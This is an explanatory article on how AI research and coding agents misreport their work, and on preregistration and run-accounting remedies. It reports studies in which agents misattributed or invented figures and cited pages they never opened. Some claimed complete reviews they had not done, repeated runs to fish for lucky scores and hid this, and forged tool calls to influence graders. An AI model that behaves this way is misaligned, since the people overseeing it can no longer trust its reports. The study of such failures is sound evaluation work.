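In the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, by Kim and colleagues (2026), nine agents were asked to write follow-up papers to fifteen recent ones in physics, chemistry and related fields. An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, first examined each submission for research integrity, and only 21 of the 135 passed. *Beyond fabrication*, by Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), re-examined the released files to check whether the failures were fabrication, as commentators often call such failures.

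About 18 criteria applied to each paper on average, and a paper that failed any of them failed the integrity check. Papers failed about 20% of the criteria overall. The failures were concentrated where the judge compared the paper with the work behind it. Papers failed 52% of the criteria on whether the text matched the code and 38% of those on whether the numbers could be traced to recorded outputs, but only 1% of those on hard-coded results. Typical cases were a paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and one that claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

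The pass rate depends on who is judging, since a second judge passed about twice as many of the 30 papers it regraded. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore also examined the numbers by hand. They labelled 256 figures from 18 papers, leaving out whole numbers because most of these are counts or years. Of the 256, 45 turned out to be settings or extraction errors. The other 211 were reported results:

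- 158 were traceable, meaning that a result file gave this value for the quantity that the paper described.
- 47 came from the wrong source, meaning that the value appeared in the agent's files only as something else.
- 6 did not appear in the files as a result at all.

After weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers, the researchers estimated that 81% of the unsupported numbers had the wrong source. Their estimates also imply that roughly a quarter to a third of all the numbers lacked proper support.

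Some of the wrong-source cases are easy to recognise. One paper gave a fidelity of 0.9992 for the agent's proposed method, but the files record that value for the baseline, the simpler method it was supposed to beat. Another gave 0.045 as an average error when it was a standard deviation, a measure of spread, from a different experiment. Others reported the result of a single repetition as the average of three. People make such mistakes too, and Smyth and colleagues seem to have made one. In their results, the ratio of 1.8 compares the shares of planted defects that agents missed, but their discussion describes it as the relative chance that a run misses at least one defect.

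The split between misattribution and invention is less certain than "four in five" suggests, because the agents' files contain so many numbers that almost any figure turns up somewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by changing the final digits of reported figures so that they were certainly wrong, and 88% of the altered figures also appeared in the files. An invented number would therefore usually have a match, and an annotator might label it a real number from the wrong source. In the sample, 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89%) had a match, about what chance alone would produce.

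The case for misattribution therefore depends on what each figure was matched to. A fidelity recorded for the baseline is a convincing source for a fidelity in the paper. A log line recording that one step took 1.57 seconds is a much less convincing source for a "multiplier" of 1.57. Misattribution is clearly common in these papers, but four in five is probably closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate. Figures with no source in the files weren't necessarily invented, either. Some of the six unmatched figures came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them.

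The sample is small, and the annotators were authors of the study. Two of them labelled 48 figures separately and agreed 94% of the time. That rate includes four labels that one annotator had revised after a check against the written rules.

### Why misattribution needs a different remedy

In the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, between 87% and 95% of the unsupported figures appeared somewhere in the run's files, so a checker that searched the files for each figure would have accepted them. The error was in what the reports said the numbers described. Such a search could identify questionable figures if unsupported numbers were usually invented and the files were small.

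Suppose the shop tests two versions of its assistant and finds a leak rate of 0.8% for the old one and 2.1% for the new one, but the agent's report gives 0.8% for the new version. Searching the results file for 0.8% wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the figure is there. The manager would notice the mistake only if the report recorded which version, run and metric the figure came from, and whether it is an average or a single result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built an automatic checker on this principle.

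Having a program fill in each figure from a named field in a results file is safer. Many of the agents in the benchmark already inserted calculated values in a similar way. This prevents typing errors, but the agent can still pick the wrong field, so the field's full name should stay attached to the figure where a checker can see it.

The two errors also need different repairs. If a number is misattributed, the correct one is probably in the files, and somebody can fix the report without repeating the experiment. If an agent invented the number, there may have been no experiment, and the rest of the report is suspect too because the agent may not have run the other tests either.

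### Results with no run behind them

Invention is easiest to prove when the agent says that a computer did something and the harness has no record of it. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases. They built a benchmark of 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science. In the main version, the model has to answer with a short program, which the harness runs before grading the output. In a second version, the model works out the answer in prose.

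The researchers then scanned the stored responses of eight model configurations for statements that a computation had already run and returned a result. Two automated annotators classified the 26 candidates they found, and two experts in the field reviewed the ones marked as fabricated. Ten were confirmed. Eight came from two versions of ClimateGPT, a model adapted for climate questions, and two from Qwen-3.6-27B, a small general model. The scan found none in the leading models.

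Ten cases show that models do this, but not how often, because the scan could find only statements with telltale wording and did not cover the models' reasoning. The leading models did produce a milder version. One problem asked how a plume of emissions spreads on an overcast night and told the models to use one standard set of coefficients, known as Turner's. GPT-5.5 ran a real calculation and said it had used Turner's coefficients, but its program used a different set, known as Briggs's. A reader who saw only the description would have thought the model had followed the instruction.

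A larger study, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found the same difference between strong and weak models. It gave 100 research tasks to eight combinations of model and harness, then had an agent acting as judge compare each of the 800 reports with the code, data and logs behind it. In 72% of the runs, the judge found that the code differed from the method the agent claimed to have used. In 60%, the report made claims that the judge could not trace to anything the agent had run. These unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight systems.

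Invented results were rarer, and their frequency varied much more between models. The judge found made-up metrics, tables or charts in 3 of 100 runs for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-max. On a sample of 50 runs, the judge agreed with human experts reasonably well (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers did not report the judge's accuracy for each kind of failure, so the individual percentages are approximate.

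One of their cases involves an invented source. An agent running on MiniMax-M3 compared the environmental and social ratings that different agencies give to the same company. The largest disagreement it found was over Volkswagen, for which it listed six ratings and cited a page on Volkswagen's website as the "primary source". The log contains failed attempts to open two other Volkswagen addresses, but no attempt to open the cited one. The ratings might be correct, since the agent could have taken them from a search result or from its training, but the citation misleads readers into thinking that it had consulted the page.

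### Evidence from ordinary use

These figures come from tests, some of them designed to be difficult, and there is less evidence from everyday work. Smyth and colleagues cite a study by Tang and colleagues (2026) of 20,574 sessions with coding agents, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. Because this is a share of those episodes, it doesn't show how many sessions included misreporting. It does suggest that misreporting is a regular part of what goes wrong outside tests.

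According to Smyth and colleagues, METR has also documented agents that fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly, and found more cheating on its hardest tasks. Anthropic now measures "false completion claims" in its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI now lists "overclaiming success" among GPT-5.6's misaligned behaviours in coding work.

### Training that rewards apparent success

Ryan Greenblatt's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes agents as pursuing apparent success instead of real success or honesty. Smyth and colleagues explain how training could produce this. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at many tasks, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. Agents often receive a single score for a whole attempt, which may include dozens of steps. If the grader sees only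 the final message, it can't distinguish a full review from a convincing claim of one. It may even give a lower score to an agent that admits it stopped halfway, so over many tasks the model learns to claim completion.

A second version of this account applies even if the grader makes no mistakes. If the training tasks are easy enough, models always do the work they report, so they never have to learn the difference between finishing a task and saying that they finished. They report unfinished work as finished only later, when a user asks for something long and tedious. A grader that reads transcripts would help in the first version, but the second would also require harder training tasks.

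Some direct evidence supports the idea that graders are to blame. OpenAI attributed its model o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. According to METR's investigation, as Smyth and colleagues describe it, agents involved in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 tried out ways of tampering with their transcripts when they expected a scorer to inspect them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of fake tool calls. Trying to influence a grader is very different from carelessly overstating a file count, but the case also shows that a transcript is reliable evidence only if the agent could not write to it.

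### Other explanations

Agents might also misreport because they have lost track of what they did. In a long session, the software around a model may shorten or drop earlier material, and the agent then has to write its report from a summary or its original plan. The plan may include work the agent never did.

Lost context can't explain all the overclaims. The files in OverclaimBench fitted within the proprietary models' context windows, although this doesn't guarantee that everything stayed there. Sonnet 5 had opened only one of 240 proofs, so it had very little context to lose. *Into the Unknown* also provides some evidence. Longer runs had lower integrity scores overall, but the relationship disappeared once Alfaqeeh and colleagues accounted for the agent and the task. If lost context were the main cause, we would expect the same agent to do worse in its longer runs. However, a run's length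 in hours is only a rough measure of how much context the agent has to retain, because it may spend most of that time waiting for a simulation.

In one of Fei and colleagues' cases, the agent clearly had information that undermined its headline finding when it wrote the report. It compared a simple model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling demand with a neural network, and found the simple model's error 22.4% lower. But the network had barely learned anything. Its R² was 0.076, on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1, and the agent itself noted that values above 0.6 were typical. The agent called the finding "uninterpretable" in the report's review section but still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

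Fei and colleagues' judge labelled 82.5% of runs as cases where the agent identified a serious flaw and left it uncorrected, though this is one of the categories whose labels they consider less reliable. They attribute the pattern to weak self-checking. The agent writes a review because the task requires one, but nothing obliges it to change the report afterwards or to compare the report's claims with the files it has just produced. On this account, the failure can occur without any incentive to mislead.

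Weak bookkeeping is a good explanation for many misattributed numbers, since an agent choosing among thousands of similar entries will sometimes pick the wrong one. It explains the claims of full review less well. An agent that had lost count would be most likely to claim completion when it had missed only a few files. But Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the collection claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

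Another possibility is that the main agent is repeating what its subagents told it. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. To test the effect of delegation, Smyth and colleagues ran six models another 1,200 times, forbidding subagents in half of the runs and requiring them in the other half. In the runs without subagents, 276 of the 342 incomplete reviews were still misleading, so false reports from subagents can't be the main cause.

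The agents read more when they had to delegate. Only 195 of their 600 reviews were incomplete, but 183 of those were misleading. The misleading share of all reviews fell from 46% to about 31%, while the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 81% to 94%. That rise could be because agents repeated subagents' claims without checking them, or because the reviews that remained incomplete were a different and perhaps harder set.

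### How to tell the explanations apart

The easiest experiment would be to give the agent, just before it writes its report, an accurate list of the files it has not opened. If its false claims came from forgetting or losing count, most of them should disappear. If it has learned that admitting gaps lowers its score, some false claims should remain, or the agent should stop mentioning the unopened files at all.

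The direction of the errors is also evidence of their cause. An agent with a poor memory should sometimes claim too little, such as by saying it sampled a collection when it had opened every file. OverclaimBench does not count such cases, because it puts every run that touched all the files into one category, whatever the agent wrote. With misattributed numbers, a researcher could compare each wrong figure with the right one. Careless copying should help and harm the agent's preferred method about equally often, whereas an agent seeking apparent success should make more errors that favor that method.

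Neither experiment would show that training caused the behaviour. To show that, a developer would have to train two copies of one model on the same tasks, grading one on its final report alone and the other on its full transcript. The nearest public evidence is indirect. OpenAI says it reduced o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that work, and they still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Smyth and colleagues take this as a sign that a narrow correction is not enough while the rest of training still favours appearing to complete the task. But the same result would follow if the graders had never been the main cause.

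## Selective reporting and criteria fixed in advance

An agent can mislead readers with accurate numbers by running a test several times and reporting only the best run, without mentioning the others. Every figure matches the results file, so tracing the numbers to their source reveals no errors. This is post-hoc selection, meaning that the agent chooses what to report after seeing the results. Agents can select metrics and datasets in the same way.

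### The best of ten equivalent runs

Suppose the shop's manager also wants to know how often the assistant answers questions about returns correctly. Its true accuracy is 70%, meaning that it would get 70% right over all the questions customers might ask. The testing agent gives it 400 fresh questions and counts the correct answers. The score varies by luck from run to run, with a standard error of

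√(0.70 × 0.30 / 400) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points.

About two runs in three will therefore score between 67.7% and 72.3%.

Now suppose the agent makes ten such runs, changes nothing between them and reports the highest score. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the expected score in the report is

70% + 1.54 × 2.3 points ≈ 73.5%.

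With three runs the expected best score is 71.9%, and with 100 runs it is 75.7%.

A difference of a few percentage points can determine whether the shop adopts the assistant. Suppose the previous assistant scored 73%, and the manager will accept only a replacement that does at least as well. The new one has about a 10% chance of reaching 73% in a single run, so the chance that at least one of ten runs reaches it is 1 − 0.90^10, or about 65%.

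The confidence interval in the report gives little warning of this, because the agent calculates it from the highest-scoring run as if it were the only one. For a score of 73.5%, the interval runs from 69.2% to 77.8% and only just includes the true accuracy. If each run has a 2.5% chance of producing an interval entirely above the true accuracy, ten runs have a 22% chance of producing at least one.

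All this assumes that the runs are independent, which is why each run had fresh questions. Many benchmarks instead use the same questions every time, so an easy set raises the scores of all ten runs. The scores then differ only because the model answers some questions inconsistently, and the agent gains less by picking the best run. Suppose the assistant always gets half of the questions right, always gets a tenth wrong, and answers the remaining 40% correctly half of the time. Its accuracy is still 70%, but the spread between runs falls to √(0.40 × 0.25 / 400), or 1.6 points, and the expected best of ten falls to 72.4%. If the model gives the same answers every time, all ten runs have the same score.

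Shared questions cause a different problem when the runs are not equivalent. If the agent tries ten versions of the assistant's instructions, one may happen to suit those 400 questions. Rerunning that version on the same questions will reproduce its high score, so new questions are needed to reveal the fluke. In one such case from *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, the agents' gains shrank by two thirds on data from a later year than the one they had tuned on.

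A fair comparison can need many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* estimates that detecting the effect of one model upgrade would take about 21 runs with each model, and that telling the agents apart on a single model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent. The highest scores came disproportionately from runs that had broken the rules, so an evaluator who keeps only the best run is more likely to keep an invalid one. The paper therefore recommends auditing the runs before ranking them.

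Reporting a best score is honest if it is labeled as the best. *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark of how well agents innovate, runs each configuration three times and openly reports the best valid result, so readers can discount it accordingly. A better method is to choose the best version on one set of data and report its score on another. In *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), agents write and revise programs that act in simulated environments. The server picks each agent's best version on 16 hidden cases and reports its score on 32 others, so luck on the first 16 does not inflate the reported score. The shop could instead average its ten runs, which would give an expected score of 70% with a standard error of 0.7 points.

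### What two AI scientist systems chose to report

Luo and colleagues looked for selective reporting in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that it could not have been in the systems' training data. A program has to accept or reject strings of coloured shapes using a hidden rule, which might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. Because the researchers controlled the rule and the data, they knew what an honest result could look like.

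In one experiment, each system had to choose four of 20 datasets to test its method on. The datasets ranged from very easy to very hard and had random five-letter names. The only clue to their difficulty was a "state of the art" score that the researchers had made up for each one, with higher scores for easier datasets. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty tiers when it could see the scores, and 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and, in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, took the first four datasets on the list, however the list was ordered.

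Both systems made these choices before they had any results of their own, so this was not post-hoc selection. The choices still affect how readers interpret a report, because a reader who sees four datasets will probably assume someone chose them for a reason.

The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data to catch any system that peeked at the test answers. A method that has learned the true rule will be marked wrong on every flipped label, so it will score about 80% or 70%. A much higher score means the system either saw the answers or changed the data. The researchers found no peeking, but in this experiment they did find the made-up and partial datasets mentioned earlier. The AI Scientist v2 used them in five of its 20 runs, with a reported accuracy of 100% in three of those five, and Agent Laboratory used them in two of its 20.

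The researchers did not find deliberate misuse of metrics either. They defined two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to strings with many different shapes and the other to strings with many different colours. They then corrupted the test labels so that one measure came out lower. A system choosing measures to make its results look better would report the higher one. When the prompt listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower of the two. The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs. In 16 others it reported neither and substituted measures of its own choice.

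The researchers did find selection in the step that determines which experiment each system develops or reports. A researcher normally compares methods on validation data, which is reserved for that purpose, and uses the test data once at the end. In both systems, however, the component that scores candidate experiments had access to their test results.

To find out whether test scores affected selection, Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each project, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They then reversed only the test scores, so the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A selector that ignored test scores would have chosen the same candidates as before.

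| System | Candidate chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best on validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst on validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best on validation data | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst on validation data | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each percentage comes from 200 trials. A careful researcher might also hesitate over a candidate that did well in training and badly in the test, since this can indicate overfitting. That concern would not justify choosing the candidate with the worst validation result because its test score was high, which The AI Scientist v2 did in about half of the trials. The experiment shows what the selectors respond to, but not how much this raises the scores in finished papers. A reader of such a paper sees only the winning candidate, and the researchers'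 automated auditor detected the selection better when it had the logs and code as well as the paper.

The systems date from 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the coding model in The AI Scientist v2, was being withdrawn, so the researchers replaced it with OpenAI's o3-mini. Current models may well behave differently, but the fault lies partly in how the developers built the software. If a selector can see test scores, a more capable model may be better at finding the highest one.

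### Agents that fish for a better score

There is evidence that newer models also report results selectively, sometimes knowingly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test that the research organisation Epoch AI ran on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique that human researchers had published too recently for the models to have seen.

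After struggling to make progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model from different points in its training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and only for some metrics. Sol's write-up did not mention its repeats. The agents that resubmitted unchanged models in the study by Chen and colleagues also relied on random variation.

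Alfaqeeh and colleagues add that the agents in InnovationEval submitted the best result for each dataset separately. This inflates an average more than choosing the single best run does. Suppose an agent makes ten runs on four datasets, with a true accuracy of 70% and a standard error of 2.3 points on each dataset. The average of a run's four scores has a standard error of about 1.15 points, so the best of the ten runs should average about 71.8%. If the agent instead takes the highest of the ten scores on each dataset, the expected average is 73.5%.

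After Epoch excluded the gains from this kind of selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gains. That figure fell to 15% when Epoch counted only the part of the method that was within the rules and compared results at similar training times. Some of that fall came from matching training times, because Sol's technique made training much slower. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the models were cheating, confused or behaving incoherently. The test also covers only one research problem.

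An agent can report selectively without intending to mislead, because it can mistake luck for progress while it works. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) analyses the logs of existing agent runs. In eight of them, agents tried to break the speed record for training a small language model. Of the experiments that these agents read as improvements, only 16% had really beaten the run's previous best result, but 91% became the basis for later experiments. In another set of runs, agents optimised hardware designs for a grader they could not see, and 29% of their supposed improvements were real. A report that presents a series of successes may therefore describe the agent's beliefs accurately but be wrong about what worked.

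### What to decide before the run

An evaluator can prevent most of this by deciding what will count before anyone sees a result. A preregistration is a dated record, made before the run, of what the evaluator will test, how they will judge it and what they will exclude. It has to settle every choice that an agent could otherwise make with the scores in view. For the shop's test of returns questions, it could read as follows:

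| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant correctly answers more than 73% of customers' questions about returns. |
| System version | The exact model identifier, with the full text of the assistant's instructions attached. |
| Conditions | The order-lookup tool works and web access is off. The harness checks both before every 50 questions. |
| Sample size | One run of 400 questions, which a script will draw from next month's enquiries. |
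| Metric | The share of answers that a named version of a judge model marks correct, using the attached grading instructions. |
| Pass threshold | At least 308 correct answers out of 400. |
| Exclusions | The script removes duplicate questions before the run. Nobody removes any afterwards. |
| Retries | One, and only if the server returns an error before the assistant replies. Refusals, empty replies and repeated errors count as wrong. |
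| Stopping rule | The run ends after 400 questions, and nobody sees a score before then. If it stops early, the report gives no verdict. |
| Deviations | The report lists every change with its date and reason, and also gives the result under the original rule. |

The threshold is 308 out of 400, or 77%, which is higher than the 73% in the claim to allow for luck. An assistant with a true accuracy of exactly 73% would reach it about 4% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 80% about 94% of the time.

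The entries on exclusions, retries and stopping can each change the verdict, even though they look minor. Suppose the assistant answers 280 of the 400 questions correctly, a score of 70%, and 40 of its failures are timeouts. If the agent decides afterwards not to count timeouts, the score becomes 280/360, or 77.8%, and the assistant passes.

Retries can inflate the score more. If the harness gives the assistant a second attempt at every question it got wrong, and the attempts are independent, accuracy rises from 70% to 70% + 0.30 × 70%, or 91%. An agent that can choose when to stop testing can also exploit small samples. An assistant with a true accuracy of 70% has about a 30% chance of scoring 73% or better after 100 questions, compared with about 10% after 400. Checking the score repeatedly and stopping when it is high raises the chance further.

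The plan should also specify the judge. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a study in which research agents checked their drafts with several automated review tools. The agents gave too much weight to the most lenient tool and cited it in their final reports. The human experts who graded the two papers rejected both, and one expert wrote that the results seemed to come from "post hoc choices".

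*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) includes an evaluation plan for a project in which coding agents search for a better training algorithm. Under the plan, no one may drop failed runs, which count toward the score under a rule that the evaluators fix in advance. The plan also distinguishes runs that crashed from runs that used up their budget normally. Once the agents have settled on a candidate, the evaluators retrain it from scratch and test it in environments kept sealed until then, so a lucky training run during the search can't improve the final score.

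### Why cheap tests need it more

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment is cheap to run. Horton and colleagues had doubted in 2023 that it had much benefit for an experiment that costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, and the same doubt may arise about a test that an agent can repeat in minutes. Researchers who study people must recruit and pay participants, so they can't afford to try hundreds of versions of an experiment. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to run, but their questions and metrics are fixed, so there is less to vary. Experiments on the behaviour of AI agents are also cheap, and researchers can vary almost everything, including the wording of the prompt, the model, its settings, the number of retries and how refusals are handled.

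Twelve wordings, three models, four settings for randomness and three ways of treating refusals make 432 versions of one experiment, and each could be defended in a report. In a simulation, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to give estimates close to a number one has just seen. The simulation covered 2,430 versions of an experiment, which differed in model family, system prompt, questions, treatment of outliers and other details. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could report three models that happened to agree and call the agreement evidence of robustness.

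Publishing the code is useful but does not solve this problem. Other people can rerun the final version and may well get the same number, but they can't see the versions that the researcher or agent tried and abandoned. They could search for alternatives themselves, though a reviewer with a deadline is unlikely to.

Preregistration takes planning time. An automated evaluation may need little of it, since an agent can draft the plan in a few minutes and a script can enforce much of it. A person still has to decide whether the plan answers the question they care about.

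### Evidence from medicine and psychology

The best evidence on preregistration comes from fields that have used it for longer. Psychologists adopted it after discovering that many of their published findings could not be replicated. Vaccaro cites a large replication project from 2015, in which 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results but only 36% of the repeat studies did. The effects in the repeat studies were about half as large.

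*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all with funding from a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and researchers increasingly had to declare their main outcome in advance, so they could no longer pick whichever outcome had improved.

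Registration may not explain the whole difference. Treatment for heart disease improved over those decades, which left new drugs less room to help. Researchers may also have tested the most promising treatments first. Comparing earlier trials with later ones can't separate these causes from the effect of registration, and 55 trials is a small sample.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary psychology papers from the same period. For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of 71 registered reports and in 96% of 152 ordinary papers.

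This comparison avoids the problem of changes over time but has others. Researchers may choose the registered format for ideas they already doubt, and many registered reports are attempts to repeat earlier studies. The format also commits the journal to publishing a negative result, so some of the difference must come from studies that would otherwise have gone unpublished. Registering the plan for an automated evaluation would not bring that part of the benefit if the developer could still withhold an unwelcome report.

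The differences in both studies are large and in the direction one would expect if selective reporting had inflated earlier results. The studies do not show how much preregistration would change reports on AI systems. Vaccaro argues for preregistering AI experiments by analogy and with the anchoring simulation, but does not compare registered and unregistered AI experiments.

### Ways around a registration

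An agent could run its test in private, find a version that passes and then register that version as if it were new. Vaccaro proposes that every registration disclose the pilot tests, including how many prompts and models the researchers tried. The proposed form also requires them to declare that they have not begun collecting data. A dishonest author can lie about both, though making a false statement in public is riskier than leaving something out.

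Fresh test questions offer better protection than a declaration. If the agent made ten equivalent pilot runs and registered the one that scored 73.5%, the expected score for a new run on new questions would still be 70%, because the pilot's luck would not carry over. This holds whether or not the agent discloses the pilot. The shop's plan gets this protection by using questions that customers have not yet asked.

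The agent could still present an old run as the new one. A third party should therefore hold the dated plan, and the harness should record the start of the run where the agent can't change it. A public registry such as OSF Registries can date the plan. A company that doesn't want to reveal its test questions can deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan and publish the plan later, so that anyone can check whether the two match.

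A timestamp does not stop an agent from registering many plans. Suppose it registers ten runs of the shop's test separately, and the assistant's true accuracy is exactly 73%. Each run has about a 4% chance of passing, so there is about a one in three chance that at least one passes. The agent could then report only a run that passed, and show a genuine registration made before it. To prevent this, the registry has to let readers find every plan for the same system, including those with no published result, and the report has to state how many there were. An agent can write a hundred plans as easily as one, so this loophole may matter more for automated evaluations than it did for clinical trials.

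Vague criteria let an agent appear committed to a plan while leaving it free to choose later. "The assistant handles returns well" allows almost any metric, and "we will exclude invalid runs" lets the agent decide which runs were invalid after seeing their scores. One way to test a plan is to give it to two people with the same made-up results file and see whether they reach the same verdict. Registering the scoring script is safer still, because nobody then has to interpret the plan's wording.

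Evaluators who want to vary the prompt or model to see whether a result holds more widely can register every variant and the rule for combining the results, then report all of them. Vaccaro notes that a study that commits to three models and reports all three is much stronger evidence than one that tests six and reports only the three that worked.

Precise criteria can also be bad ones. The shop's original definition of a leak did not cover a message confirming that somebody is a customer. If the manager notices this before the run, she can amend the plan and date the amendment. If she notices it after seeing the results, the report should give separate outcomes for the original and improved definitions. Silently keeping a rule known to be wrong would not help, and Vaccaro accepts deviations if the researchers disclose and justify them. The reader then has to judge whether the new rule corrects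 a mistake or was chosen to avoid reporting a failure. An amendment that turns a pass into a fail deserves less suspicion than one that turns a fail into a pass.

A registration also can't reveal a fault that its author did not anticipate. If the leak test's plan had not required a check of the lookup tool, 600 conversations with an expired password would have met every criterion in the plan.

Some researchers worry that strict plans will discourage unexpected discoveries, which have been important in the study of AI models. Many useful tests also need adjusting along the way. A staged plan can state these adjustments in advance. In one of Vaccaro's examples, if accuracy in the pilot is above 90%, the researchers switch to harder questions from a reserve set. Researchers can label findings that nobody foresaw as exploratory in the report.

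Suppose the agent notices that the assistant answered only five of 11 questions about gift cards correctly. An assistant that was 70% accurate on every topic would get five or fewer right on a given set of 11 questions about 8% of the time. If the agent looked through 20 topics of that size, it would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one such result. The report should still mention gift cards, because the weakness may be real and customers would want the shop to find it. It should also say that the agent looked at 20 topics. The shop can then register a new test with 200 questions about gift cards.

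## What a report of no failures establishes

"No failures found" can describe a careful test of a sound system, or a test that never reached the system at all. Strike's *Don't ask the model if the agent did its job* comes from a company whose AI agent attacks clients' systems to look for security holes. It lists five situations behind the phrase "no findings":

1. The target was down.
2. A firewall blocked the agent's scanner in the first minute.
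3. The login details that the client supplied did not work.
4. A program that the agent needed was missing from its environment.
5. The agent tested the target properly and there was nothing to find.

In a sixth case, a fault appeared during the test and the detector missed it. A client who reads "no findings" will assume the fifth case.

Strike, which sells these tests, reports that the web browser its agent relied on was missing in 66 of 180 runs, and that its system for detecting such problems detected only 14 of these cases. In the other 52, nobody knew that the agent could not use a browser.

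### Accounting for every run

The remedy for the first four situations is a run account, a table that shows what became of every run. Suppose the shop repeats its leak test with 300 planned conversations:

| Stage | Runs |
|---|---|
| Planned | 300 |
| Started (the budget ran out before the rest) | 270 |
| Excluded: the lookup tool returned errors | 60 |
| Excluded: the model's server failed | 20 |
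| Excluded: the judge gave no verdict | 10 |
| Valid | 180 |
| Failed: the grader found a leak | 0 |
| Passed: the grader found no leak | 180 |

The rows have to add up, so a reader can check them with a pencil. "Passed" means only that the grader found no leak.

*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up existing software, publishes an account of this kind. Eight agents each made three scored runs on each of 32 tasks, for a total of 768. The account also lists 414 runs that did not count. Most were failed connections to the model (215) or cancellations by the infrastructure (108), but 65 were eligible runs left out because only the three most recent counted. According to the account, runs were selected by completion time and status, not by score. Without that explanation, leaving out the 65 eligible runs would look like post-hoc selection.

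A preregistration could adopt exclusion rules from published benchmarks. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) treats a run as inconclusive when it measures nothing about the agent, and records each rerun beside the original. *ETA* (2026), a paper on agents for physical tasks, gives a more detailed list of grounds for exclusion, including failed setups, unavailable services and missing records. If an agent runs out of time in a working environment, *ETA* keeps the run and counts it as a failure.

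An agent can also break the environment. *InfraBench* (2026) tests agents that maintain servers and networks, where one wrong command can cut off the machine. It retries attempts that fail during setup, but scores every attempt in which the agent has started work. If the agent does so much damage that the grading program can't run, the attempt scores zero, so an agent can't get a retry by breaking the environment. The report lists these attempts as "uncovered".

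### Timeouts and errors

*EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, uses a more generous rule. It excludes attempts that time out and repeats them until one finishes. This can raise a score as much as dropping the timeouts would in the shop's test of returns questions. If an agent succeeds in 60% of attempts, answers wrongly in 20% and times out in 20%, it scores 60% when timeouts count as failures. If the evaluators instead repeat each timed-out attempt until it finishes, and every attempt has the same chances, its expected score is 60/80, or 75%. The final table then has no missing results to alert readers to the timeouts.

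Timeouts may be rare in *EverydayBench*, which allows 50 minutes per turn, but they are common elsewhere. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, were timeouts. With some harnesses, the share was about 68%.

Whether a scoring rule is strict or lenient depends on what the test is for. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on biological data, counts crashes as failures and describes this as conservative. That is true for a test of useful skill, because an agent can't raise its score by crashing. In a test of whether a model can do something dangerous, the same rule would make the model look safer each time the harness crashed. In the shop's leak test, the lenient mistake would be to count the 120 missing runs as passes and report 300 out of 300.

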